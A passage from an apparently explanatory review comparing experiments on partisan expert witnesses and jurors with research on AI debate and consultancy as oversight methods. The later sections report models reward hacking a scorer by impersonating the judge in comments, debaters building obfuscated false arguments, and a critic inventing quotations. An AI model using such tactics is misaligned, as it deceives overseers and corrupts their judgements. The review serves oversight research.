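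Strong evidence may restrain experts more than a reminder does. In 2016 Bradley McAuliff and Jeana Arter asked 100 specialists in witness suggestibility to review a police interview with an allegedly abused five-year-old. They varied which side had retained the specialist and how suggestive the questioning was. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed* reports that, despite its title, allegiance to the retaining side was more apparent when the interview was not blatantly flawed. Prosecution experts devoted a larger share of their comments to points that helped the prosecution than defence experts did, by 0.84 standard deviations. Allegiance thus seems strongest where the evidence is open to interpretation, which is also where the parties are most likely to need experts.

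### Whether testifying together reduces the bias

Experts surveyed by England's Civil Justice Council split almost evenly on whether concurrent evidence made them more neutral. Margaret Kovera, whose experiments on opposing experts cast doubt on *Daubert*'s safeguards, tested this directly in a project at John Jay College in New York between 2010 and 2013. The National Science Foundation paid $260,000 for three studies, one each on experts, lawyers and jurors.

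In the study of experts, *Testing the Waters* (Perillo, Perillo and colleagues, 2021), clinicians and advanced doctoral students in clinical psychology had to decide whether a mock defendant was criminally responsible for his part in a bank robbery or whether his mental state excused him. The researchers first measured whether each participant leaned towards the prosecution or the defence, then randomly assigned them to work as party experts in an ordinary trial, as party experts giving concurrent evidence, or as court-appointed experts. The party experts worked for the side they already favoured.

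The participants reviewed the evidence, wrote a report and testified in a mock courtroom. The experts giving concurrent evidence also wrote a joint statement before they testified. Participants judged the defendant's responsibility after reading the evidence (93 people), after finishing the report (52) and after testifying (48).

Concurrent evidence did not remove the bias. Under both procedures, the prosecution's experts considered the defendant more responsible than the defence's experts did, by 1.87 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.06 to 2.67). With a gap that large, the average prosecution expert would rate the defendant as more responsible than about 97% of defence experts would. The experts' ratings did not change significantly over time, so neither the joint statement nor the joint session brought the two sides' ratings closer. The two procedures produced similar reports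 and only slightly different testimony.

In the study, experts under the two procedures differed on average by only 0.04 standard deviations in how responsible they thought the defendant was. These averages combine the prosecution's and the defence's experts, so they might not have changed even if concurrent evidence had drawn the sides together, with the prosecution's experts lowering their ratings and the defence's raising theirs. The better test is whether the gap between the sides was narrower under concurrent evidence.

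The study was too small to test that precisely. If the 48 experts who testified were divided evenly, each procedure had about eight for each side. A rough calculation puts the margin of error for the difference between the two gaps at about 1.4 standard deviations either way. The researchers could have been confident that concurrent evidence narrowed the gap at all only if it had eliminated most of it. Nearly half the participants also left before testifying, and those who stayed may have been unusual. The result counts heavily against the claim that concurrent evidence makes experts behave like disinterested scientists, but a moderate improvement remains possible.

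The court-appointed experts did better. The John Jay project's report, also reproduced on Grantome, says that these experts' earlier leanings towards the prosecution or defence did not influence their ratings. They had the same range of attitudes as the party experts, so an attitude seems to have affected the evaluation mainly when the expert was also working for the side it favoured. There were again few participants, perhaps eight leaning each way by the end. A gap as large as the party experts' would probably have been visible, but a gap of half a standard deviation could easily have gone unnoticed.

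Wigmore would have welcomed that result, but it is an average across a group. A court usually appoints one expert, whose own views could still matter a great deal. The study also had no correct answer about the defendant's responsibility against which to compare the experts' opinions, so it cannot show that the court-appointed experts were more accurate.

It also does not test the more modest argument for concurrent evidence, which is that two experts can show the judge exactly where they disagree even if they remain just as partisan. Seeing where the experts disagreed proved useful in *ASIC v Cassimatis*.

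### Which experts lawyers choose

Concurrent evidence might also change whom lawyers hire. Its supporters hoped for less extreme experts, while Edmond expected more stubborn ones.

The John Jay project tested both predictions. The researchers told each lawyer, at random, that the case would use either ordinary or concurrent expert testimony. The lawyers read about the defendant's mental state and evaluated the CVs of six experts, who varied in expertise (high or low) and bias (high, low or ambiguous). They rated each expert's desirability, competence, trustworthiness, experience and credibility, and chose one to hire.

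Under both procedures, lawyers rated the highly biased experts as the most desirable. But 56% of the lawyers hired the expert with high credibility and low bias, about three times the share expected if they had picked one of the six experts at random. Neither the procedure nor the lawyer's side affected that choice. The lawyers may have liked the idea of a biased expert but worried about how one would look to a jury.

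On this evidence, neither the supporters nor Edmond predicted correctly. But the lawyers chose only once, from six CVs that the researchers had written, without a client or an opponent. They could not interview the experts, reject all six or keep looking until they found someone both impressive and helpful, as Gross thinks lawyers do to get the experts they want. A study of hiring before and after a court adopted concurrent evidence would be more informative.

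Experts also choose whom they will work for. Short describes a 2016 survey in which Tess Neal asked American forensic psychologists whether they would work on a death penalty case. Of the 206 who completed it, 68% would accept work from the prosecution, the defence or the court, 20% would refuse everyone, 9% would work only for the defence and 2% only for the court. Those who supported the death penalty less were more likely to limit themselves to the defence, or to the defence and the court. Even if lawyers chose at random from the experts willing to work for them, the two sides' experts would therefore differ in their views on the death penalty before reading the case file.

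Only the study of experts seems to have been published as a journal article. In a June 2024 list of her work, Kovera (2024) includes the study of lawyers only as conference talks from 2015 and 2023, and the study of jurors only as a conference poster from 2014. The main source for the results of those two studies is therefore the short project report, which gives neither the number of participants nor the effect sizes.

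### Whether jurors rely on credentials

In the study of jurors, researchers tested how concurrent evidence affects listeners. They showed members of the public eligible for jury service a one-hour re-enactment of a robbery trial in which the defendant pleaded insanity. They varied four things: whether the experts testified separately or concurrently, whether they used plain language or jargon, which side's expert had the better credentials, and how strongly the evidence supported insanity.

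When the experts testified separately, jurors tended to agree with the one who had better credentials, however strong or weak the evidence was, but credentials made no difference to their judgements when the experts testified concurrently. Across the study, the strength of the evidence affected verdicts, and the researchers concluded that concurrent testimony had not interfered with jurors' ability to think through the evidence.

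This is the most encouraging experimental result for concurrent evidence, and it has a plausible explanation. In *Complex Scientific Testimony* (Cooper, Bennett and Sukel, 1996), mock jurors watched a trial over whether industrial chemicals called PCBs had caused a plaintiff's illness. An expert's credentials swayed them when the testimony was complex but not when it was simple. People seem to rely on credentials when they cannot follow the argument. Experts who answer the same question one after the other may be easier to follow, as Heerey argued, so jurors may rely less on their credentials.

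But jurors can ignore credentials without judging the evidence any better. The John Jay researchers had hoped that concurrent evidence would make jurors more responsive to the strength of the evidence, but the project report claims only that it did no harm. Credentials can also be a useful guide. They weren't in the researchers' trial, because the researchers gave the better CV to each side's expert in turn. In *Wells*, Judge Shoob might have reached a better decision if he had given more weight to the credentials of Ortho's distinguished epidemiologist and less to how certain that epidemiologist sounded.

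The nearest published test was less favourable. In *Mental state at time of offense in the hot tub*, Krauss, Gongola and colleagues (2018) presented an insanity case to 150 people from a jury pool, varying whether the experts testified traditionally or concurrently and whether the parties or the court had chosen them. Neither change affected the verdicts. Concurrent evidence made the experts who favoured the defence seem more credible but did not help jurors understand the testimony. Jurors' existing views of the insanity defence significantly affected their understanding, their opinion of the experts and their verdicts.

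These results do not necessarily conflict. In the John Jay trial, better credentials helped the prosecution in some versions and the defence in others. Removing their influence could therefore change many individual verdicts without changing the overall proportion of insanity verdicts. Krauss and colleagues' experiment was also fairly small. If 75 jurors saw each format, a difference of less than about 16 percentage points in verdicts could have been due to chance. Still, the experiment directly tested, on laypeople, supporters' claim that the procedure makes evidence easier to understand. The English and Australian judges who praise concurrent evidence are used to technical disputes and can ask questions when they are lost, whereas the jurors in the experiment probably could not.

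### Whether jurors defer to the court's expert

The judges Cecil and Willging interviewed for the Federal Judicial Center nearly always decided in line with the expert they had appointed. Experiments with mock jurors can show whether the appointment itself persuades people.

Brekke, Enko and colleagues (1991), in *Of Juries and Court-Appointed Experts*, showed 686 registered voters a video of a rape trial. Of these, 540 deliberated as jurors and 146 were alternates who gave their views without deliberating. The expert testimony concerned either a lie-detector test or rape trauma syndrome, a pattern of symptoms that some victims show after a rape. The testimony came either from the parties or from a neutral source, and was either one-sided or balanced. A control group saw the trial without any expert testimony.

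Jurors gave the neutral testimony no more weight than the parties' testimony, which counts against the fear that they will treat a court-appointed expert as infallible. They also considered the trial just as fair and the judge just as competent. But the jurors who deliberated were less responsive to whether testimony was balanced or one-sided when it came from a neutral expert than when the parties presented it.

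The second finding suggests a subtler danger than simple deference. Jurors may listen less critically when they do not expect a witness to mislead them, or the contest between the parties may direct their attention to what each expert says. In either case, neutral testimony would need to be better than party testimony, because jurors would notice fewer of its flaws. The finding is somewhat less secure than a sample of 540 jurors would suggest, because people who deliberate together influence one another and are not fully independent observations.

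Cooper and Hall (2000), in *Reaction of mock jurors to testimony of a court appointed expert*, found much more deference. Their mock jurors heard a civil case about a person injured in a car accident. In some versions, only the two sides' medical experts testified. In others, a third medical expert, appointed by the court, supported either the plaintiff or the defendant. The plaintiff was always an individual, while the defendant was either an individual or a corporation. Jurors sided with the court's expert except when that expert supported a corporation.

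The exception shows that jurors did not defer automatically, but it is hardly reassuring. Whether the defendant is a corporation does not affect how badly the plaintiff's neck or back is hurt. The jurors apparently rejected the neutral expert because they disliked the party the testimony favored, rather than because they had found a weakness in the medical evidence.

Cooper and Hall's court-appointed expert also broke a tie between two doctors, so jurors may simply have counted opinions. Cecil and Willging had the same doubt about real appointments. To measure how much the court's endorsement added, researchers would need another version of the experiment in which one of the parties called the third doctor. If jurors followed that doctor just as often, the majority, not the appointment, would have persuaded them.

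### Experts who do not know which side is asking

Christopher Robertson, a law professor, proposed a way to get a neutral opinion without asking the judge to find an expert. A party asks an intermediary to choose a qualified expert, and the intermediary pays the expert to review the case without revealing which side made the request. In principle, this removes the influence that Murrie and colleagues isolated, since their experts' opinions shifted because of which side they believed they were on.

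Robertson and Yokum tested whether such "blinded" experts would persuade jurors. A national sample of 275 mock jurors watched an online video of a medical malpractice trial with two medical experts. In the control version, both were ordinary party experts. In the other versions, either the plaintiff's or the defendant's expert had reviewed the case blind, and some jurors also heard the judge explain what blind review meant.

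Jurors considered the blind experts significantly more credible. A blind expert roughly doubled the odds of a verdict for the side that called them, and raised or lowered the simulated damages by more than $100,000. Robertson and Yokum suggest that jurors who are unsure whether a doctor was negligent hedge by awarding less, and that a blind expert makes them more certain. They conclude that a party could sensibly use a blind expert even if the judge gave no special explanation.

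This experiment separates persuasion from accuracy unusually clearly because the researchers wrote negligent care into the case, making negligence the correct finding. Jurors trusted the blind label equally whether the expert was right or wrong. In the control version, only 46% of jurors found negligence. A blind expert for the patient would double the odds of that finding, raising the figure to about 63%, while a blind expert for the doctor would halve them, lowering it to about 30%. The average across these two versions would be around 46%, the same as without a blind expert.

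That is to be expected when researchers attach the label at random. Outside the experiment, which side a blind expert supports would depend on the facts. If blinding removes a real bias, blind experts will be right more often than hired experts, and jurors who trust them more will reach better verdicts. Murrie and colleagues' results give a reason to expect the first step, and Robertson and Yokum's results support the second. No experiment described here has tested both steps together by blinding some real experts but not others and comparing the resulting verdicts with the truth.

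Selection, Gross's main objection to hired experts, could also make the "blind" label misleading. If the doctor's lawyers could commission blind reviews until they got a favourable one and conceal the rest, the jury might hear from an expert who was sincere and had no client, but whose opinion was unrepresentative. A court could prevent this by making each side disclose how many blind reviews it had commissioned.

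### Whether judges do better

Nearly all of these experiments used laypeople as mock jurors, but judges also defer to experts. Short describes a 2015 study in which Julie Blais gave 75 Canadian judges parts of a court transcript with an expert's assessment of the risk an offender posed. Of the judges, 77% relied heavily on the expert's opinion and accepted all of it, 22% accepted some of it, and one disregarded it. Heavy reliance was sensible if the expert was right, which may have been the case, but the study does not show how the judges would have reacted to a bad assessment.

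In 2000, Kovera and McAuliff tested whether judges were more likely to admit sound research than flawed research. The Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court* describes the experiment, in which judges read about a psychologist who planned to testify about her own research in a sexual harassment case. The researchers varied the quality of that research, and the judges were as likely to admit the flawed study as the sound one. Jacqueline Chorn and Kovera got a similar result in 2019 with judges, lawyers and mock jurors. No group's decisions depended on how reliable or valid the expert's evidence was.

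Some safeguards have worked better in narrower tests than they did in Kovera's earlier experiments. In 2015 Jacqueline Austin and Kovera found that cross-examination could teach jurors to notice a missing control group. In the same year, Angela Jones and Kovera found that an opposing expert, aided by a visual demonstration, could make jurors more sensitive to the reliability of scientific evidence. These results somewhat strengthen the case for party experts. They suggest that jurors can learn to recognise a specific error when someone explains it well, which is a more modest ability than judging which of two experts is right.

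### An experiment on partisanship

A decisive test of whether a procedure reduces partisanship would need experts, random assignment to sides, and cases with known answers. Researchers could run one with fire investigators. They could burn furnished rooms, starting some fires as an arsonist would and others by staging an accident, and give the investigators the photographs, samples and witness statements. Half the investigators, chosen at random, would believe they were working for an insurer that suspected arson, and the rest would believe they were working for the owner. The researchers would also randomly assign them to testify separately, to write a joint statement and testify together, or to report to the court.

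The main measure would be the gap between the two sides' estimates of the chance of arson, and the second would be each estimate's distance from the truth. Both are needed because experts can move closer together and still be wrong. If investigators who met in private all accepted a false sign of arson, the gap would disappear and errors would rise. McClellan would be right if concurrent evidence reduced both the gap and the errors, and Edmond would be right if the gap remained.

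The experiment would need many experts. Suppose working for a side separates the two groups by 0.7 standard deviations, about the middle of Murrie and colleagues' range on the checklist, and concurrent evidence halves this gap. A simple comparison would need roughly 250 experts for each side under each procedure, or about 1,000 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement over separate testimony. Asking each expert to judge several fires would reduce the number. So would assigning experts to the side they already favour, as the John Jay researchers did. With a gap as large as the 1.87 standard deviations they found, about 145 experts would be enough to detect a halving, but assigning experts this way would no longer separate selection from allegiance. A larger version could include both kinds of assignment and let real lawyers interview and choose some of the experts.

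### An experiment on deference

Researchers could then use recordings of the same testimony to test whether lay people judge or defer. Each mock jury would see a case in which the court's expert was right or one in which the expert was wrong, without knowing which. The researchers would measure how much more often juries followed the expert when the expert was right than when the expert was wrong. If juries followed the expert equally often in both cases, they would be deferring, even if they felt they had weighed the reasons.

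In the table's invented example, the court's expert is right about 80% of the fires. Only two verdicts are possible, so a jury that rejects a mistaken expert's opinion reaches the correct verdict.

| How the juries behave | Follow the expert when right | Follow the expert when wrong | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defer | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Trust the expert often, but without discernment | 85% | 85% | 71% |
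| Show some discernment | 85% | 50% | 78% |
| Show strong discernment | 95% | 40% | 88% |

The juries with some discernment still do worse than those that always defer, because they reject a good expert too often. Whether to encourage independent judgement therefore depends on both the expert's accuracy and the jurors' discernment. If the expert were right only 60% of the time, the juries with some discernment would reach the correct verdict 71% of the time, compared with 60% for those that always deferred.

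The jurors should deliberate, since Brekke and colleagues found that deliberating jurors were less responsive to the content of neutral testimony. The researchers should count juries as well as jurors. Other juries should hear about the same fires from two party experts under cross-examination, from the same two experts testifying together, or from a blind expert opposing an ordinary one. To separate the effect of the label from the effect of the testimony, some juries would watch identical recordings and be told different things only about who had chosen the expert.

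## What experiments with AI debate and consultancy have found

Researchers who study AI debate usually choose questions whose answers they already know, so they can count how often the debate judge (the person or weaker AI model that decides) picks the right answer.

### Why the honest side should win

The proposal in *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In the basic version, two AI systems play a zero-sum game in which they take turns making short statements, and a person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information.

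Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. One system, Alice, says Alaska, and the other, Bob, says Bali. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The best answer depends on every argument about every destination, but the person judging needs to follow only one line of argument, because each system has a reason to choose the strongest point against its opponent.

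The mathematical version replaces the person with a simple procedure that can check only small steps. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below a million. The procedure can't count them, so Alice must also state how many lie in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of those two figures must be wrong. Bob points to the wrong half, Alice divides it again, and after about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, which the procedure can test. Every false total leads to a false claim small enough to check, so Alice does best to tell the truth from the start. Irving and colleagues proved that ideal debaters could settle any problem in PSPACE, a very large class that includes perfect play in long board games. A procedure that could only check one system's proof would be limited to NP, which computer scientists believe is much smaller.

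"AI Safety via Debate" also reports a small experiment in which two systems argued about what an image showed by revealing pixels to a weak image classifier. With six pixels revealed, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. Neither system could fake a pixel, which matters because debate cannot settle a question if the evidence stays hidden.

### Arguments too long to refute

In the prime-counting example, Bob has to know which half contains the error. He might have to count the primes himself to find out, which he could do under the 2018 theory because it allowed both debaters unlimited computing power.

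In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe debates between people on physics questions, with human judges. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither debater could find. The honest debater knew the conclusion was false but could say only that there must be a mistake somewhere.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Mathematicians can prove that it has smaller factors without being able to find them. A dishonest debater who denies this can pick a number X and claim that there are no factors below X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater cannot say which without finding a factor. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would succeed, because the honest debater could explain why factoring is much harder than testing whether a number is prime. The honest debater had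 no similar explanation to offer against their physics arguments.

To build an obfuscated argument, the dishonest debater picks a relevant-sounding claim that would support the false answer and has about an even chance of being true. The debater then supports that claim with others chosen the same way, and repeats this many times. The result may have hundreds of steps, and the debater doesn't know which are false. If one of 1,000 steps is wrong, checking ten at random will find it 1% of the time. The judge can't simply distrust long arguments, because honest ones can be just as long, and a dishonest opponent can always claim that they contain an error nobody has found.

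Theorists have partly solved this problem. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols that let an honest debater win with a practical amount of computation, even against a far more powerful opponent. But the debaters must write out the whole argument in steps a person could judge, which gives up much of the advantage of following a single line of argument.

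*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the second debater's task instead. The first debater, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller ones. The second, the estimator, only has to say how likely each is to be true. The prover must then pick a probability that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, so if neither side can locate the error, the prover loses. Some correct arguments lose too, namely those whose conclusion would change if the probabilities shifted slightly. The July 2026 version corrects a mistake in an earlier proof of the main theorem.

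### The first experiments

The early experiments mostly used reading-comprehension questions about a long passage. The debaters could see the passage, but the debate judge saw only what they quoted from it. Debates of one or two rounds between people did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) allowed a freer exchange in which the judge could ask questions and make requests. This helped when skilled people argued but not when GPT-4 did.

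In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues got good results with AI debaters on the same kind of question. More persuasive debaters led judges to more accurate decisions, but more persuasive consultants made their decisions less accurate. Recchia and colleagues explain that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, who still argued for the wrong answer half the time.

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested whether these results held more widely. They used nine sets of questions, including mathematics, logic, science and questions about images, with AI models as both debaters and debate judges. Debate produced more accurate decisions than consultancy on every set. But when the researchers hid no text from the debate judge, debate was at best slightly better than letting the weaker judge model answer alone. Extra rounds of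 argument made no significant difference.

The researchers also tried open consultancy, in which the consultant argues for the answer it would have given anyway. Judges found the consultant equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. In the matching form of debate, where one debater chooses its answer and the other must oppose it, judges accepted slightly fewer correct answers than in open consultancy but far fewer wrong ones.

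That trade can be worthwhile even if it doesn't raise overall accuracy. Suppose an AI system answers 84 out of 100 questions correctly, and a judge accepts 90% of its answers whether or not they are right. The judge makes about 77 correct decisions and approves about 14 wrong answers. If debate leads the judge to accept 80% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones, the judge makes about 75 correct decisions but approves only eight wrong answers. Developers who train the system on these decisions would then reward its mistakes much less often.

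### People judging debates on unfamiliar subjects

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested people and AI models on the same material. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten scientific and technical developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic flight. In one pair, about American policy in the 1970s, the false statement fitted the mistaken belief that supersonic aircraft had never existed, and the true one fitted the fact that they had. No outside experts checked the pairs.

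The researchers recruited 507 people online and divided them among five conditions. About half the participants in each condition started with a mistaken general belief about their topic. In the main debate condition, participants chose a statement, rated their confidence, read one debate and chose again. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued the opposing sides, each taking three turns of up to 100 words.

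Among people who read a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain (p = 0.028). Among those who instead read an exchange with a single consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, even though they became more confident.

The contrast is less clear than it looks, because the debate group started well below the 50% accuracy expected from guessing. A group that starts that low by bad luck will tend to improve regardless of what it reads. The percentages are consistent with 92 people in the debate condition and 80 in consultancy, and with groups that small, the nine-point difference in final accuracy could be due to chance.

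Another condition strengthens the case for debate. Its participants also read a debate and chose individually before a group discussion. Their accuracy rose from 52.0%, slightly above chance, to 63.0% after the debate. The gain was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests, but an unusually low start can't explain it. Across the two conditions combined, accuracy rose from about 47% to 61%. Debate therefore probably helped, though people still chose the wrong statement about two times in five.

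People's confidence was a useful guide to which of their decisions to trust. Across these two conditions, people who rated their confidence at 85 or more after the debate were right 75% of the time, but only about a quarter of decisions met that threshold. An overseer could accept those decisions and send the rest for closer checking.

In a fourth condition, people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, close to the result for people tested on the question they had read about. The correction may spread to related beliefs, as Carro and colleagues infer from this result, but 58.4% was not significantly better than guessing.

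### Groups of people

Carro and colleagues also tested whether groups would do better than individuals by combining people's separate decisions. With majority voting, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When more confident people's votes counted for more, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result for human debate judges. Both gains were statistically significant. Most of the improvement probably came from the debates rather than the voting, since individuals who read the debates were right about 61% of the time.

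Discussion did not significantly improve accuracy. Groups of two to four people talked for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator, and their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. In the fifth condition, each person discussed the debate with two AI models that argued for opposite statements. Accuracy rose from 50.5% to 54.3% after the debate and to 57.1% after the discussion, but neither change was significant.

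### AI models as debate judges

The results for AI models were much less consistent. Carro and colleagues first let models answer from what they already knew. They then instructed half of each model's debate judges to start from a correct general belief about the topic and half from a mistaken one, to imitate the mix of beliefs among people. The table shows the five commercial models' accuracy before and after debate, with asterisks marking statistically significant changes.

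| Debate judge | Using its own knowledge | With an assigned belief |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85% → 90%* | 52% → 53% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% → 96% | 53% → 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% → 91% | 50% → 60%* |
| GPT-4o | 86% → 85% | 54% → 61%* |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% → 79% | 52% → 51% |

Most of these models already had the relevant facts, so debate could add little and sometimes risked leading them away from a right answer. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, no better than guessing. The assigned beliefs may not imitate human beliefs well. The instructions told a model to answer from a given viewpoint but also to change its view if the debate gave strong reasons, and a model that kept its mistaken view may only have been following the first instruction.

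Larger groups of models were no more accurate. Requiring groups of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to reach consensus cut their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Models in the minority tended to switch to the majority's answer. When consensus was optional, those with the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while those with the wrong answer corrected it only 17.7% of the time.

Mixed groups, whose seven members were drawn from different models, did better. Discussion raised their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, and mistaken minorities changed their answers more often than correct ones. Carro and colleagues also gave the models in these groups different personas, so they cannot tell whether the better results came from the variety of models or of personas.

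### Experts who may change sides

In standard debate, neither side may concede. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed that rule in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* and told two AI experts to find the truth together.

Each expert first answers a difficult multiple-choice question alone. If their answers differ, they exchange arguments for up to five turns. On each turn, an expert reads the other's argument and looks for the crux, the premise or step that explains why they disagree. It then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. The exchange ends when they agree or run out of turns. A weaker model then reads the exchange and decides.

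Jiang and colleagues tested this on 620 graduate-level and specialist questions where exactly one of the two experts started with the right answer. They used two pairs of experts, two weaker models as debate judges and three sets of questions, making 12 combinations. The new procedure did better than standard debate in ten of them, with an average accuracy of 62.1% against 49.2%. The gain was 21.3 percentage points for one pair of experts, GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, but only 4.3 for the other, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.

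Exactly one expert was right each time, so a debate judge who chose by coin toss would have scored 50%. Standard debate therefore did not help the judge choose between the experts. When the judge saw each expert's arguments with no exchange between them, the score was 57.0%. Always trusting the better expert of each pair would have given 64.6%, slightly more than the new procedure, but an overseer would have to know in advance which expert was better.

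The debate judges contributed very little to the 62.1%. The experts reached agreement on at least 96% of the questions, and in the cases Jiang and colleagues report, the debate judge accepted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607. The figure therefore mostly measures how often the experts settled on the correct answer. This deference also explains why the procedure helped the weakest debate judges most. With stronger judges, standard debate did slightly better.

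Jiang and colleagues use the term "agreement trap" for cases where both experts settle on a wrong answer. The expert that was right at the start gives way, and the debate judge sees two capable systems in agreement and no sign of an error. This must have happened on roughly a third of the questions, given how often the experts agreed and how often the final answer was wrong. On the hardest set, debate led GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong answer more often than the right one. Experts often reported high confidence in wrong answers, so their confidence gave little warning.

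These errors occurred without anyone trying to deceive. Jiang and colleagues assume that the experts generally follow their instructions and reason reliably, and they accept that a dishonest system could defeat both their procedure and standard debate. They consider the two similarly vulnerable but did not test this. Their procedure may be more vulnerable, because a deceptive expert could pretend to look for the crux while leading an honest one to a false answer. In a standard debate, the honest expert would at least keep objecting. The procedure is promising for systems that make honest mistakes, but debate was meant to work with systems that people have no reason to trust.

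### Why the results differ

Studies disagree partly because some experiments hide the source text from the debate judge. A judge who cannot see the text has little to go on, so almost any relevant quotation helps, and in the 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, a tool confirmed that each quotation was genuine. The weaker models acting as judges still did best when they read the text themselves. Such experiments show that debaters can bring out evidence, but they are a weaker test of whether a judge can follow reasoning beyond its own ability, which is the harder problem in supervising a more capable system.

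People in the experiment by Carro and colleagues were like debate judges without the passage, because the debaters knew facts that the people did not. Most of those facts were probably in the AI models' training data. This difference may explain why debate helped people more. It may also explain the findings of a 2025 study by Salman Rahman and colleagues, which also looked at debate judges with different prior beliefs. Carro and colleagues report that debate did better than consultancy in that study too, but that people, who started with higher accuracy, gained less from it.

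The gap in ability between the debaters and the judge also matters. In the 2024 experiments, the weakest model was apparently unable to use the arguments, while a model as strong as the debaters did better answering alone. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tried to define more exactly when debate helps. They had one model propose a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a second model, the critic, say whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then decided whether the solution was correct. They checked its decisions against tests or answer keys.

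They compared this with open consultancy for five pairings of stronger and weaker models. Their measure gave equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions, so a debate judge could not score well by approving everything. Adding the critic raised the score by 7 to 16 points in three pairings, mainly because the debate judge approved fewer wrong solutions. It made no difference in the other two.

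In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the debate judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better, and the judge often stopped checking when it had a critic to rely on. In one of these, the judge had checked the solution in 82% of its correct decisions under consultancy but only 31% under debate. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, particularly since the successful ones also involved the most capable models. But before anyone relies on a critic, it is easy to test whether it recognises wrong solutions better than the judge and whether the judge checks what it says. Elasky and colleagues also found that the critic's opening statement produced almost all the benefit, and later rebuttals added nothing.

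A procedure can look good or bad depending on the baseline it is compared with. Ordinary consultancy is easy to beat, but always agreeing with a consultant that chooses its own answer is a much harder baseline. In the 2024 experiments, such consultants were right on 88% of the questions with hidden texts, 84% of the other written questions and 71% of those with images.

Recchia and colleagues found this kind of baseline hard to beat in experiments with people. In their first study, 192 participants questioned an AI model that they knew was usually right, and half of them first read its arguments for both answers. Reading both sides helped when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage. In their second study, participants researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. The researchers also reanalysed data from an earlier experiment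 with more encouraging results, in which people working with a model had done better than either alone. They concluded that the people had probably contributed knowledge the model lacked, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

### Training with debate

In all the AI experiments in the preceding two sections, researchers told already trained models to argue. The original proposal was to train models through debate, so that they learn to give answers that survive criticism. This training also gives them many chances to discover what fools the judge.

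In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind on competition-style mathematics problems. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), one model produces solutions and another scores them. Training makes high-scoring behaviour more common, whether it earned the score by being correct or by exploiting the scorer's weaknesses, which researchers call "reward hacking".

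Under the usual method, the scores kept rising while the solutions got worse. The model learned to write in authoritative language, declare problems flawed and insert comments that impersonated the debate judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments.

For debate, the researchers added a critic. The same model played solver and critic, and a weaker model judged each exchange eight times. If six of the eight decisions favoured the solution, the solver scored 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results of this training.

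With the critic, the debate judge remained accurate for much longer and the solver's accuracy did not collapse. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% under the usual method and 77.3% when the researchers trained the model directly on the correct answers. The stability is more valuable than the modest two-point gain, because developers without an answer key cannot tell when a model has passed its peak and should stop being trained.

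However, although the researchers told the critic to confirm correct solutions, it learned to object to nearly everything because it was rewarded more whenever the solution lost. In early trials, it won almost every exchange because its very long criticisms impressed the debate judge. A 150-word limit prevented this, but may also have kept the critic from explaining subtle errors.

When the researchers made the debate judge weaker, the critic invented quotations and accused the solver of misreading the problem. Letting the solver reply restored its accuracy almost to its level with the stronger judge. Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals added nothing, but the two results are consistent because their critics had not been trained to win. A right of reply probably helps more against a critic that has learned to bluff.

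A similar experiment in 2026 by a team led by Wells had a less reassuring result. Kenton and colleagues report that debate training also made that solver more accurate, but that the critic increasingly won with spurious objections. They note that the model already did very well on Wells's easier problems before training, and they think this is why Wells's team handicapped it by limiting the length of its reasoning. These differences make the two results hard to compare directly.

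## How far evidence from courts carries over to overseeing AI

Each of the main court procedures has a rough counterpart among AI oversight protocols. Here, "disagreement resolution" means the procedure in which Jiang and colleagues let two AI experts change sides. "Delegation to a trusted model" means letting one model check another, usually because the checker is older or weaker and people have more experience with it.

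| Court procedure | Nearest AI protocol | What they share |
|---|---|---|
| Opposing party experts | Debate | Each side gains by exposing the other's mistakes |
| One party expert with no opponent | Consultancy | The decision maker hears the case for only one answer |
| Court-appointed expert | Open consultancy | A single expert chooses which answer to give |
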